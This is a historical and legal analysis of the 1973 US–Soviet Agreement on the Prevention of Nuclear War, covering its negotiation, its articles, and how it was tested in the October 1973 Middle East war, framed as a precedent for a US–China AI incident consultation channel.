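# The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War and AI crisis consultation

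## Why Washington and Moscow negotiated the agreement

The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* is a short accord between the United States and the Soviet Union. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Washington on 22 June 1973, and it took effect the same day. The two governments promised to avoid military confrontations and to enter "urgent consultations" whenever a risk of nuclear war appeared, but they gave up no weapons. The agreement is now relevant to AI policy because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, and the 1973 agreement is an earlier case of two rival powers promising to talk before a danger escalated. Before the channel was agreed, the Hoover Institution's *Things Not Foreseen at Paris* had already used US–Soviet détente as a reference point for relations with China, and included AI among the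 reasons the rivals have to coexist.

### Détente and the earlier agreements

Détente, the easing of US–Soviet tension in the late 1960s and 1970s, started badly. Henry Kissinger was then Nixon's national security adviser and ran most of the diplomacy with Moscow himself. In *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, he recalls a run of crises in 1970 alone, among them Soviet troops on the Suez Canal and a Soviet submarine base under construction in Cuba. Nuclear parity pushed both governments toward talks. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and neither could attack the other without expecting its own destruction. In May 1972 they signed SALT I, a set of limits on strategic weapons that *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* calls an imperfect milestone for détente.

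Four other agreements dealt with crises and accidents rather than the number of weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis, the two governments set up the 1963 hotline, a direct teletype link between their capitals. An agreement of 30 September 1971 required each government to warn the other at once of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. CVCE's *Agreement on the prevention of nuclear war* lists it among the forerunners of the 1973 text. The Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972 set rules for warships and military aircraft operating close to each other. The Basic Principles, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 29 May 1972, were twelve general promises of restraint. Kissinger (1973), in *News Conference by Henry Kissinger*, compared them to a roadmap for a road that nobody was forced to travel.

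### A treaty against nuclear use

The 1973 agreement began as a much more ambitious Soviet proposal. In April 1972 Brezhnev proposed to Kissinger a pact against nuclear use, and a Soviet draft treaty reached the White House on 12 May, shortly before the Moscow summit. A later version, from September 1972, appears in the notes to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, part of the State Department's published diplomatic record. The first article of that version flatly committed the two powers "not to use nuclear weapons against each other."

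Washington found this unacceptable for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union had far larger conventional forces in Europe, and NATO relied on the threat that the United States would use nuclear weapons first if those forces attacked. A promise never to use them against the Soviet Union would have removed that threat. Second, a pact covering only nuclear war between the two superpowers would have left Moscow free to act against a third country, such as China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and Washington was building a new relationship with Beijing but had no treaty obligation to defend it.

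On 21 July 1972 the White House put hypothetical cases to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, to test the proposal. The Soviet answers, in the Office of the Historian's *Message From the Soviet Leadership to President Nixon*, are the clearest guide to what the treaty would have meant. The Soviet leaders replied that the United States could use nuclear weapons to repel a conventional Soviet attack on NATO, but that both powers should then "localize" the nuclear fighting and do nothing to make their own countries targets. A West German reader would have found this worse than a refusal, since it described a nuclear war in Europe that spared the American and Soviet homelands. The Soviet leaders also said that neither power could use nuclear weapons to help a country with which it had no treaty, in the Middle East for example, or to respond to the entry of foreign troops into India, because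 then the treaty "would be almost pointless." The message did not name China, but the same reasoning would have covered it.

An earlier Soviet offer also gave the Americans reason to be wary. Kleiman (1973), a *New York Times* journalist on leave, recounts in *Preventing Nuclear War*, a report from London, that Moscow made the offer in July 1970, during the SALT talks. It proposed that the two powers act together to prevent a "provocative" attack by another nuclear state, or retaliate jointly if they were too late. Washington rejected the offer immediately and told its NATO allies.

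### Why the White House kept talking

Washington could easily have justified a refusal in 1972. The best evidence on why it did not refuse is a British record of Kissinger's meeting in Washington on 10 August 1972 with Sir Thomas Brimelow, a senior Foreign Office diplomat. The record was posted online by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Kissinger told Brimelow that the administration could act firmly against Moscow only if Americans saw that it was ready to work for détente. Nixon therefore did not want to rebuff Brezhnev. Kissinger also compared bargaining with Moscow to peeling an onion. He thought the Soviets opened with extreme demands, retreated when the other side stayed calm, and could eventually be drawn into talks that would make the proposal harmless.

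Kissinger disliked both of his staff's drafts, and on the same day the British diplomat Thomas Brimelow and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Kissinger aide, wrote a third. British officials called the business "Hullabaloo." According to Brimelow's record, no American official outside the White House knew of the Soviet proposals, so a foreign government was helping to draft US policy that the State Department had not seen. Brimelow thought any text that Moscow could accept was likely to weaken confidence in the American deterrent, and that it would be better to drop the matter. But he doubted that anyone could dissuade the White House, so he advised London to make the next message to Brezhnev "as harmless as possible."

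Kissinger meanwhile kept the Chinese informed. On 14 August 1972, one of his staff read a note to Huang Hua, China's ambassador to the United Nations, according to a summary in the Office of the Historian's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*. The note set out American opposition to a non-use treaty, and Huang repeated that China also opposed the Soviet proposal.

By September the American objections had become four conditions. They survive in a paper dated Moscow, 13 September 1972, which the archive has mislabeled. The heading of the Office of the Historian's *Note From the Government of the Soviet Union* (1972) attributes it to Moscow. But the text opens with the words "The President has considered," every point in it is an American objection, and Kissinger was in Moscow from 9 to 15 September. It is almost certainly the US position. Any agreement, on these terms, had to:

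- avoid any hint of a condominium, meaning joint rule of world affairs by the two superpowers;
- avoid implying that nuclear war against third countries remained an option;
- avoid making conventional war look legitimate;
- leave existing alliances and other commitments alone.

The paper was in the White House file of exchanges with China, and Kissinger referred to it when he met Huang Hua six days later. The conditions thus served both as a bargaining position toward Moscow and as a reassurance to Beijing.

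Moscow was also pressing the idea in public. The National Security Council memorandum *Handling of Soviet Non-Use of Force Resolution in the UN* (26 September 1972) describes Soviet lobbying for a General Assembly resolution that would renounce force and prohibit nuclear weapons.

On 2 October Kissinger handed Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, an American counter-draft. It was a declaration, not a treaty, and committed the two powers only to "work toward the establishment of binding obligations" against nuclear use. Gromyko was dismayed and complained that it was weaker than the Basic Principles. According to the Office of the Historian's transcript, Kissinger immediately gave ground, suggesting that the United States could perhaps "essentially accept" the binding first article and put its reservations in the other articles. He promised a definite answer in November. Moscow did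 not win the main point in the end, although this conversation alone suggests that it would.

### The bargaining of 1973

The negotiations moved slowly that winter, at least partly by design. The Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Tape Subject Log* lists "avoidance of obligation" and "delay" among the topics of a talk on 2 February 1973 between Kissinger and a visitor who was probably Sir Burke Trend, the British Cabinet Secretary. The log from the Nixon Foundation shows that on 5 March Kissinger reported to Nixon on the draft and on the work of Trend, Brimelow and Sir Denis Greenhill, the head of the Foreign Office. Ten days later he was discussing changes to what the White House called the British proposal.

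The negotiations could not be delayed indefinitely, because Brezhnev was due in Washington in June. On 8 March Dobrynin told Nixon that the nuclear treaty and the Middle East were Brezhnev's two highest priorities for the visit, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that month's diplomacy. In May Kissinger spent four days with Brezhnev at Zavidovo, the Politburo's hunting preserve outside Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on their first meeting there records that they mainly discussed this agreement and mentioned strategic arms only in connection with it.

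What came out of Zavidovo is known in unusual detail, because Kissinger gave it to the Chinese. On 15 May he met Han Hsu, deputy chief of China's new liaison office in Washington, in the White House Map Room, and handed over the current draft, the earlier Soviet one, and American comments on each change. All of it is in the CIA's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1973), a declassified file. The main differences were these:

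| Subject | Earlier Soviet draft | Draft after Zavidovo |
|---|---|---|
| Danger of nuclear war | The two powers "solemnly agree to remove" it | Removing it is "an objective of their policy" |
| Wars to exclude | Nuclear war between the two powers | Also nuclear war between either power and a third country |
| Conflicts among other states | Consult if they seem to carry a nuclear risk | Consult only if the risk is of nuclear war involving one of the two powers |
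| Whom each side may inform | Allied governments | Also the UN and other governments |
| Commitments left untouched | Treaties and agreements | Also "other appropriate instruments" |

The signed text kept the substance of the right-hand column and met nearly all the American conditions of September 1972. The change concerning conflicts among other states removed a general right to intervene in them, the part that most resembled condominium. The phrase about other instruments was for China's benefit. The Americans meant it to cover presidential letters and communiqués, the only form their commitments to Beijing took. Kissinger told Han that Gromyko had complained about the Americans acting as China's lawyer.

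The American comments still deserve some suspicion, because Kissinger was using them to persuade a government that disliked the agreement to accept it. They describe the article on conventional force as tougher than before, but its wording arguably became softer. In the Soviet draft the two powers "will refrain" from force, while in the later one they "proceed from the premise that they will refrain."

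Moscow gave up the treaty form and the ban on nuclear use, which had been the purpose of its proposal. Washington gave up its preference for a mere declaration and accepted a standing duty to consult, which was missing from its October 1972 counter-draft but appeared in both drafts in the table. Kissinger told reporters that the agreement was a general statement of policy that required no particular action by the United States, and so did not need to go to the Senate as a treaty.

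### What each side wanted

Kissinger gave different audiences different reasons. He told the British about American domestic politics and his aim of making the Soviet proposal harmless. He told Han that the United States wanted to gain time and to bind Moscow to consult before any military action. A Soviet attack on China without consultation would then break an agreement with Washington and give the United States a legal basis for acting on behalf of a country with which it had no alliance. In June he spoke to the press about restraint and a "structure of peace." These accounts are compatible, but the one given to Beijing relied heavily on a document that, as Kissinger conceded in public, had "nothing self enforcing" about it. Kleiman thought such an agreement was unlikely to stop Soviet leaders who had decided to strike China's nuclear installations.

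Soviet motives have to be inferred mostly from what Soviet leaders said and did, and much of that concerned China. According to Kissinger's account to Han in the CIA file, Brezhnev took him hunting at Zavidovo and said that their two countries had a joint responsibility to stop China from becoming a big nuclear power. Dobrynin later made sure Kissinger had understood that the remark was serious. Kissinger said he had rejected it. The other motive was status. After the signing, Brezhnev spoke of the two countries' "special responsibility" for world peace, and Soviet commentators ranked the agreement first among the twenty or so the two governments had concluded since May 1972. Kleiman read this as a claim to parity in managing crises, in addition to the parity in weapons that SALT had recognized. If that was the aim, Brezhnev could concede on the wording, because the existence of a bilateral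 agreement to consult about nuclear danger anywhere in the world was enough to confer that status.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that both superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. They thought these challenges could raise the chance of war between them. This broader argument fits the 1973 agreement well, and on that view the allies had grounds to suspect a condominium.

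Some European officials thought Brezhnev had simply exploited Watergate and Nixon's need for a successful summit, but the timing gives this explanation little support. Brimelow found the White House determined to continue the talks in August 1972, when the scandal was still small, and the text moved toward the American position in the spring of 1973, when the scandal was growing fast. Watergate may have made Nixon keener to sign something in June, but it did not get Brezhnev better terms.

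### How allies and China received it

Kissinger told reporters on 22 June that several NATO allies had taken part in close consultations "over an extended period of time." This understated Britain's involvement and overstated that of the other allies. In October 1972 Kissinger had told Gromyko that only the English knew, apart from a vague hint to the West German negotiator Egon Bahr. A West German minister told Kleiman that Chancellor Willy Brandt, President Georges Pompidou of France and the British prime minister, Edward Heath, were the only allied leaders who knew about the negotiations, and that they learned of them in the final stages. Brandt kept his promise of silence and did not tell even his own foreign and defense ministers.

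West German officials spent the summer seeking reassurance that the agreement would not require the United States to consult Moscow before defending an ally under attack. Foreign Minister Walter Scheel flew to Washington on 11 July, and Defense Minister Georg Leber raised the matter again within a week. Leber said on his return that the agreement would become invalid the moment the East attacked a NATO member. His claim went further than the text, which leaves alliance obligations untouched but has no clause ending the agreement in a war. The Bonn newspaper *General-Anzeiger* still suspected that Washington might try talking to Moscow first if faced with a conventional war in Europe.

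France opposed the agreement outright. Between 1958 and 1962, Charles de Gaulle had repeatedly asked the United States to give France and Britain a right of consultation on nuclear danger anywhere in the world. The French particularly resented that Washington had refused its allies what it now granted to Brezhnev.

The Chinese were also unhappy with the agreement, despite being briefed on it. Kissinger said on the day of the signing that he had no particular reason to think they would approve. American officials began to play down the agreement while Soviet officials were still celebrating it. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly said that it "does not mean a hell of a lot."

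## What the agreement requires, article by article

Moorer's dismissal fits most, but not all, of the agreement. The *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* has a preamble and eight articles, and fills two pages of the United Nations Treaty Series. Articles I to III are promises about general conduct, and governments could argue for years about whether someone had broken them. Article IV, the consultation duty, requires both governments to take a specific action at a specific time. The other four articles cover whom the two governments may inform, which commitments remain unchanged, and when the agreement starts and ends.

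### The promises of restraint (Articles I to III)

In Article I, the two governments agree that removing the danger of nuclear war, and of the use of nuclear weapons, is "an objective of their policies." A government can fail to reach an objective without breaking a promise. The next sentence is firmer, saying that they "will act in such a manner as to" prevent situations that could dangerously worsen their relations, avoid military confrontations, and exclude nuclear war, both with each other and with other countries. It still doesn't require either government to perform or give up any specific act.

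Under Article II, each government is to refrain from threatening or using force against the other, the other's allies or any other country. The wording weakens this commitment, because the governments only "proceed from the premise" that each will refrain, and the promise holds only "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security."

A reporter raised the second problem at Kissinger's press conference on 22 June 1973. The reporter said that Soviet leaders had evidently thought invading Czechoslovakia did not endanger peace, and that Washington had thought the same about North Vietnam, and asked whether the qualifier left a large loophole. Kissinger answered that a country going to war could not decide the matter alone, because other countries' reactions also determine whether peace is in danger. He added that moving large forces into sovereign countries would violate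 the spirit of the agreement. But he would not apply the article to particular cases, and he exempted the American bombing of Cambodia because it was already under way during the negotiations, although the agreement contains no exemption for operations in progress.

Kissinger read the list of protected countries broadly. A reporter asked whether China counted as a Soviet ally, since Article II mentions only the allies of the other party. Kissinger replied that "other countries" covered everyone anyway. Another reporter asked about the Brezhnev Doctrine, Moscow's claim that it could intervene in socialist states to keep them socialist. Kissinger said the agreement made no distinction based on a country's domestic system. This implies that Article II applied inside the Soviet bloc too, though he did not say that it replaced the doctrine.

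The agreement does not ban nuclear weapons. UN General Assembly Resolution 2936 of 4 December 1972 had gone further. The German legal commentary *Interpretation des Washingtoner Abk. zur Verhütung von Atomkriegen vom 22.6.1973* (1974) records that the resolution paired the renunciation of force with "the permanent prohibition of the use of nuclear weapons." Reporters asked Kissinger why the agreement did not include such a ban, or at least a promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He said the two governments had chosen to prevent war itself, because other countries depended on what would happen if someone attacked them. If prevention failed, he said, "there is no particular restraint then about how it is conducted."

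Article III requires both governments to conduct their relations with each other and with all other countries in line with the agreement's purposes. Kissinger said this made the obligations multilateral even though the agreement was bilateral. He somewhat overstated this, because no other country signed the agreement, gained a right to take part in consultations, or had a procedure for complaining about a breach.

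### The consultation duty (Article IV)

Article IV is a single long sentence. Its trigger has four parts, and any one of them is enough:

1. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union appear to involve the risk of a nuclear conflict.
2. Relations between one of them and another country appear to involve that risk.
3. Relations between other countries appear to involve the risk of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union.
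4. Relations between other countries appear to involve the risk of nuclear war between one of the two powers and some other country.

A war between third countries, even a nuclear one, therefore does not trigger the duty to consult unless it threatens to draw in Washington or Moscow. The duty applies less clearly to accidents, because the trigger depends on "relations" between countries, and a faulty radar that shows incoming missiles is not obviously a matter of relations. The 1971 accidents agreement covered that case. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* lists the detection of unidentified objects by warning systems among the events that required immediate notification.

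Article IV provides no arbiter, joint committee or list of warning signs, so in practice each government decides for itself whether a risk appears to exist. The threshold is low, because a risk only has to "appear." TASS's *Key facts about the USSR-US Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018), a summary by the Russian state news agency, misstates the trigger as a risk that "emerges." Under the actual wording, a government that sees a danger has grounds to demand talks even if the danger later proves imaginary, though the other government can reply that it sees none. Kissinger's remark about the reactions of other countries would help the alarmed side, but he was discussing Article II and did not extend the point to consultation.

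Kissinger also gave two different accounts, on the same morning, of what triggers the duty to consult. In his opening statement, he said the duty arose whenever there was a danger of "nuclear confrontation," including one caused by "developments elsewhere in the world," which is close to the text. Later, when a reporter asked whether Article IV made the United States a mediator between Moscow and Beijing, he said no and explained that the duty applied "if either of the countries contemplates nuclear war with any other country." He called it a mutual restraint and denied that it created "a right of intervention all over the world."

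Kissinger's second account suited an audience worried about joint US-Soviet dominance, but it is much narrower than the agreement's text. A government can create a serious nuclear risk with conventional forces without contemplating nuclear war. It would then have to consult under the text, but might not have to under Kissinger's second account.

Article IV requires the two governments to start consultations "immediately" once the risk of nuclear conflict appears, but it does not require them to consult before they act. A government could send troops, create the danger and then open consultations without breaching Article IV, although it might well have breached Article I. The wording is weakest against a surprise attack, because until the attack comes the risk may be apparent only to the government planning it. Article IV therefore does not clearly make Moscow consult before it moves, although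 Kissinger had promoted the agreement to the Chinese partly on that basis.

The phrase "make every effort" requires both sides to try "to avert this risk," meaning the nuclear risk rather than the war that gives rise to it. Each side can cite the phrase to argue that the other should halt an operation or restrain an ally. It does not oblige either side to accept a proposal, pull back forces or keep talking for any length of time.

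Much of what would make the duty easier to apply is absent:

- **Channel.** Article IV does not mention the hotline or say who should speak to whom. A letter, an ambassador's visit or a summit would all do.
- **Deadline.** "Immediately" has no number of hours attached.
- **Information.** Neither government has to explain what its forces are doing or share its intelligence. Each could read out a prepared statement and call that consultation.
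- **Verification.** No one checks whether the talks took place in good faith, or whether what either side told the other was true.
- **Penalty.** A government that refuses to consult loses nothing under the agreement.

On 30 May 1973, about three weeks before the signing, the two governments approved regulations for the Standing Consultative Commission, which dealt with compliance under the 1972 arms limits. The protocol containing them appears in the State Department's *Bilateral Treaties in Force as of November 1, 2007* (2007). The governments created no equivalent body for the consultation duty, though they knew how to set one up. There is a case for leaving the duty so open, since leaders in a crisis can use whatever channel works and cannot quarrel over a missed deadline. But they also have to improvise the arrangements during the crisis.

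### Informing others and keeping commitments (Articles V and VI)

Article V leaves each government "free to inform" the Security Council, the UN Secretary-General and other governments of the progress and outcome of consultations, and neither can forbid the other to do so. It does not require them to inform anyone, and the two could agree to tell nobody. Kissinger promised that the United States would "of course" use the clause to inform its allies, but this was American policy, which the Soviet Union had no duty to match. Informing allies also falls well short of including them in the talks.

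Article VI lists three things the agreement does not "affect or impair." The first is the right of individual or collective self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which permits a state to defend itself or help defend another state against armed attack. The second is the rest of the Charter, including the Security Council's role in keeping the peace. The third is each government's obligations to allies and other countries in "treaties, agreements, and other appropriate documents."

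Kissinger described Article VI as a fallback that would keep existing alliances in force if prevention failed. The wording is broader, because it does not require prevention to fail first. An American president could defend a NATO member from the first hour of an attack while consulting Moscow. This answers the West German fear that Washington would have to consult Moscow before fighting. It also leaves a large loophole, since governments that use force nearly always claim to be defending themselves or helping an ally, and Article VI does not specify who decides whether the claim is true.

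### Legal form and present status (Articles VII and VIII)

Article VII gives the agreement unlimited duration, and Article VIII brought it into force on signature. It has no clause on withdrawal, review or amendment. In American terms it is an executive agreement, which the president concludes without the Senate's consent. The United States registered it with the United Nations on 12 February 1974, and the English and Russian texts are equally authentic. These features mark it as an international agreement, since a joint statement would not normally have them.

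American officials were less consistent about whether the agreement bound anyone. A reporter pointed out that the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had gone to the Senate, although it too required no positive action. Kissinger replied that the test ban had changed American arms policy, whereas this agreement formalized principles and did not impose obligations that applied "automatically to concrete specific circumstances." Yet he had also called the agreement "a formal obligation" and said that neither side could use force in circumstances threatening peace without breaching its letter and spirit. He warned against reading it like "a sharp lawyer," because then it would have no significance. Kleiman noticed in the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question* that Kissinger first gave the impression that the agreement was non-binding and later tried to explain this away, presumably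 after the Soviets objected.

In private the administration went further. Scowcroft, in *Memorandum From the President's Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs*, reported to Nixon that the American side had answered a critic of the agreement by saying that it "imposed no obligations, only objectives," and that it excluded the allies of both powers from any obligations there might be. The first claim fairly describes the opening of Article I but is wrong about Article IV, under which the two governments "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations." The agreement is better read as legally binding, with one fairly concrete duty and no means of enforcing it.

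The end of the Soviet Union did not clearly end the agreement. Russia told Washington in a note of 13 January 1992 that it would continue to fulfil the obligations in Soviet international agreements. *Arms Control Agreements* (1993) quotes a similar statement about arms limitation that Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, made on 29 January. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treats Russia as continuing the Soviet Union's obligations.

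The American position is less definite. In 2007 the State Department still listed the 1973 agreement, but under the Soviet Union, with a notice that the United States was reviewing whether the agreements listed there still applied. Russia Matters says the agreement remains in force, citing its unlimited duration. It is probably still in force between the United States and Russia, but neither the State Department's list nor the Russian statements establish whether the United States considers it in force.

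### A worked case

Suppose a country that has a defense treaty with the United States goes to war over a border with a country that has one with the Soviet Union, and the superpowers at first stay out of the fighting. Article IV does not apply unless the war appears to carry a risk of nuclear war involving either superpower. Articles I and III already give each superpower a reason to calm its ally. It is unclear whether they may keep supplying weapons. When a reporter asked Kissinger about arms supplies to the two sides in Indochina, he did not answer that part of the question.

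Then B starts to lose, and the Soviet Union flies troops into B. The articles now apply as follows:

| Article | Soviet Union, which moves troops | United States, which has not |
|---|---|---|
| I | Avoid a confrontation with the United States; a large airlift is hard to square with this | Avoid a response that produces the confrontation |
| II | Refrain from force or threats against A | Refrain from force or threats against B and the Soviet Union |
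| III | Handle relations with B consistently with the agreement | Do the same with A |
| IV | Consult at once if a nuclear risk appears, with no duty to ask first or withdraw | Consult at once too, even though it did not move |
| V | May inform B, the UN and others | May inform A, the UN and others |
| VI | May help B resist an armed attack | May help A resist an armed attack |
| VII and VIII | Still bound; the war does not suspend the agreement | Still bound |

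Article VI creates a problem when A and B each accuse the other of attacking first, because both superpowers can then claim to be defending a victim. Moscow adds that its troops are only guarding B's capital and threaten nobody. Washington can cite Kissinger's view that moving large forces into another country goes against the spirit of the agreement, but he gave that view at a press conference, and it does not bind the Soviet Union.

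The next question is whether a nuclear risk "appears" to exist. Washington thinks it does, because American and Soviet forces may soon be fighting each other. Moscow disagrees. Under Kissinger's narrower account of Article IV, Moscow owes no consultation as long as it is not contemplating nuclear war. The American case is stronger on the article's wording, but Washington can do little with it except ask for talks.

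If Moscow agrees to talk, the airlift can continue during the talks. Washington might then put its own forces on alert to show it is serious. It would call the alert a precaution, but Moscow could call it a threat of force under Article II and a new source of nuclear risk under Article IV. The United States would not have to warn the Soviet Union before ordering the alert.

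## The October 1973 war and the agreement's later record

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, fifteen weeks after the agreement was signed. They wanted to recover the Sinai and the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States armed Israel. Within three weeks the Soviets had threatened to send troops and the Americans had put their forces on alert, much as in the worked case.

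### What Moscow knew before the attack

On 23 June, the day after the signing, Brezhnev kept Nixon and Kissinger up late in California and warned them that war might break out in the Middle East unless the two powers encouraged negotiations. Nixon agreed that the matter was urgent but decided nothing, and Kissinger complained privately that the Soviets had raised it without preparation. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr 2003), an annotated collection of declassified documents, describes the conversation.

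Moscow did not yet know Egypt's plans. On 3 October the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, told the Soviet ambassador in Cairo that war was imminent, but Soviet leaders learned the timing only on the morning of the attack. These dates come from a TASS journalist in Cairo whom American diplomats suspected of working for Soviet intelligence, and Burr could not confirm everything the journalist said. But the dates fit the evacuation of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria, which was under way by 4 October. American intelligence noticed the evacuation but thought a quarrel between Moscow and the Arabs was a more likely explanation than a coming war, and Moscow did not correct the mistake.

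Kissinger, secretary of state since September, complained to the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on the first day of the war. In *Record of a Conversation with US Secretary of State H. Kissinger*, Dobrynin (1973) wrote that Kissinger treated the evacuation as evidence that Moscow had known of the attack in advance and kept it from Nixon. Dobrynin rejected this and answered that the Soviet Union had neither directed nor encouraged the attack, which is not quite a denial that it had known. Kissinger complained about the damage to Nixon's confidential relations with the Soviet leaders but did not accuse Moscow of breaking the agreement.

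Brezhnev would have had a mixed case for staying silent. On 3 October Moscow knew only that two countries were about to launch a conventional attack, and it expected them to lose. This did not clearly meet the trigger in Article IV. A warning to Washington would probably also have reached Israel, and so betrayed Egypt. But Brezhnev had told Nixon in June how dangerous such a war would be, so he could not easily have argued that he saw no risk to the superpowers. His silence fits badly with the promise in Article I to prevent dangerous situations, but it was not a clear breach of the duty to consult.

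### The airlifts

Once the fighting started, the two governments were in contact almost daily, mostly through Kissinger and Dobrynin. Kissinger recalls that their private exchanges, later called "the Channel," had become the main venue for US–Soviet relations in 1971. The National Security Archive's *TELECON Amb. Dobrynin/Secretary Kissinger* (1973) records a call on 13 October about the timing of a Security Council meeting, in which Kissinger urged Dobrynin to privately indicate Moscow's position and reminded him that "you and I have handled crises before."

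The contact was frequent but not always honest. On 10 October Moscow offered to let a ceasefire resolution pass in the Security Council if a third country introduced it. Kissinger told Dobrynin that the resignation of Vice President Spiro Agnew might delay the American answer and that this was "not a delaying tactic," according to the National Security Archive's summary of the call. But Burr finds that Kissinger was stalling to give Israel time to regain ground, and that he told the Israeli ambassador, Simcha Dinitz, to hurry. Brezhnev guessed as much, and said in a message that Dobrynin passed on three days later that the Americans seemed to be waiting to see how the battle developed.

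By 10 October, Soviet aircraft were also carrying supplies to Egypt and Syria, which encouraged both to keep fighting. Dobrynin recorded that on 9 October Kissinger raised a report that the Soviet chargé in Amman had urged Jordan's king to join the war. Nixon ordered a full military airlift to Israel on 13 October, and within two days the Pentagon had scheduled seventeen flights a day. Kissinger told his staff that prolonging the war would force the Arabs, rather than the Americans, to ask for a ceasefire. Neither the Soviet nor the American government consulted the other before starting its airlift, and both were making a confrontation more likely while they discussed how to end the war.

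The first nuclear danger may have come from Israel. Burr writes that Prime Minister Golda Meir rejected military advice to use nuclear weapons but had Israel's Jericho missiles armed and put on alert, at least partly to influence Washington. Dinitz may have raised this with Kissinger in private on 9 October, though no American record of it is public. Even if he did, the agreement did not require Kissinger to consult Moscow over a threat of nuclear war between Israel and its neighbors by itself.

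### Kissinger in Moscow, 20–22 October

By 18 October Israeli forces had crossed the Suez Canal and Sadat wanted a ceasefire. The next day Brezhnev wrote to Nixon of a "more and more dangerous situation" and of the two powers' responsibility to contain it, and asked him to send Kissinger to Moscow for urgent talks. This was very close to the situation described in Article IV, because one government saw a growing danger from a war between other countries, asked for immediate talks, and got them. Burr's account of the letter mentions no appeal to the agreement.

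Kissinger accepted the Soviet proposal within hours. In the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between Secretary of State Kissinger and the Soviet Ambassador*, he assures Dobrynin that Washington does not take an urgent Soviet proposal lightly. In his memoirs, which the editors quote beneath the transcript, he gives another reason for accepting, which is that the trip would gain "at least another seventy-two hours for military pressures to build" and keep the issue out of the United Nations until he had an acceptable outcome.

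While Kissinger was in Moscow, Nixon instructed him to go further and agree with Brezhnev on general terms for a settlement, which the two powers would then press on their allies. Kissinger was shocked and ignored the instruction because he wanted to keep Moscow out of any later peace process. A joint settlement of this sort was also the kind of US-Soviet condominium that he had spent a year assuring allies and China the 1973 agreement would not create.

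In four hours of talks on 21 October, Kissinger and Brezhnev drafted the ceasefire resolution that the Security Council adopted overnight as Resolution 338. This was the closest the two governments came during the war to the consultation that Article IV promised. But Kissinger cabled the American ambassador at the UN to proceed slowly, and the next day, in Tel Aviv, he told Meir that Washington would not protest violently if Israeli forces moved during his flight home.

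### The broken ceasefire

The ceasefire began on the evening of 22 October and collapsed the same night. Who fired first is unclear, but Israel sent large forces across the canal and cut off Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev suspected that Kissinger had made a secret deal with the Israelis. Kissinger later wrote of a "sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened them.

On 23 October Brezhnev used the hotline, then ten years old. The editors' notes to *Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon* (Brezhnev, 1973) record that the first copy arrived at 12:36 p.m. and that Nixon replied at 1:10. Thirty-four minutes is a good response time for any crisis channel, but Nixon replied that he understood the Egyptians had broken the ceasefire. The next day the State Department's own intelligence chief, Ray Cline, concluded that Israel was violating it to isolate Egypt's Third Army.

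That afternoon the two powers sponsored a second resolution, which called on the armies to return to their earlier positions. On the morning of 24 October, Kissinger blamed "the madmen in the Middle East" in a call to Dobrynin and promised to put pressure on Israel. He warned the Israelis that relations would suffer if they attacked again, but that afternoon he told Dinitz that he had instructed the American ambassador at the UN "to delay and confuse" the question of going back to the original line.

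### The letter and the alert

Sadat now asked both superpowers to send troops. Early that evening Kissinger told Dobrynin that Washington would oppose this and added, "if you want confrontation, we will have to have one." A few hours later, in *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*, Brezhnev (1973) proposed that the two powers send contingents to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire. He wrote that if Nixon would not act jointly, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally," and he asked for an immediate reply.

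Brezhnev appealed to an "understanding" that the two powers would act jointly, though he did not name the 1973 agreement, and he made his proposal before moving any troops. He was therefore consulting in form, but he was also making a threat.

The documents in Burr's collection and those of the Office of the Historian give this sequence for the next seventeen hours:

| Washington time | Event |
|---|---|
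| About 10 p.m., 24 October | Dobrynin dictates Brezhnev's letter to Kissinger by telephone |
| 10:20 p.m. | Kissinger and Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, agree that Moscow is exploiting Watergate |
| 10:30 p.m. | Senior officials begin a White House meeting that lasts into the early morning |
| 11:41 p.m. | Admiral Moorer orders DEFCON 3 |
| 11:55 p.m. | The White House asks Sadat to withdraw his invitation to Soviet troops |
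| 5:40 a.m., 25 October | Nixon's reply reaches the Soviet embassy |
| After 6:40 a.m. | NATO allies learn of the alert |
| 3:40 p.m. | Brezhnev's answer reaches Washington |

DEFCON 3 put American nuclear-armed units on their highest peacetime state of readiness. The officials also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers toward the eastern Mediterranean. They feared that the Soviets had stopped their airlift to Egypt to free the planes to carry troops. Nixon wrote in his memoirs that he asked for the meeting and wanted "even the shock of a military alert," but Burr finds that he did not see the letter until the next day and took no part in the discussions.

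Moscow had no warning. Kissinger hoped to keep the alert secret, though the news soon reached the press. (The Air Force was still treating the alert as classified when it released an official history in 2009, as the National Security Archive discovered.)

The reply in Nixon's name was the clearest use of the agreement during the war. Kissinger and his colleagues rejected the joint force and warned that unilateral action would have "incalculable consequences." They argued that such action would violate the Basic Principles of 1972 and Article II of the 1973 agreement, on refraining from force. They proposed instead that American and Soviet non-combat personnel help the UN supervise the truce.

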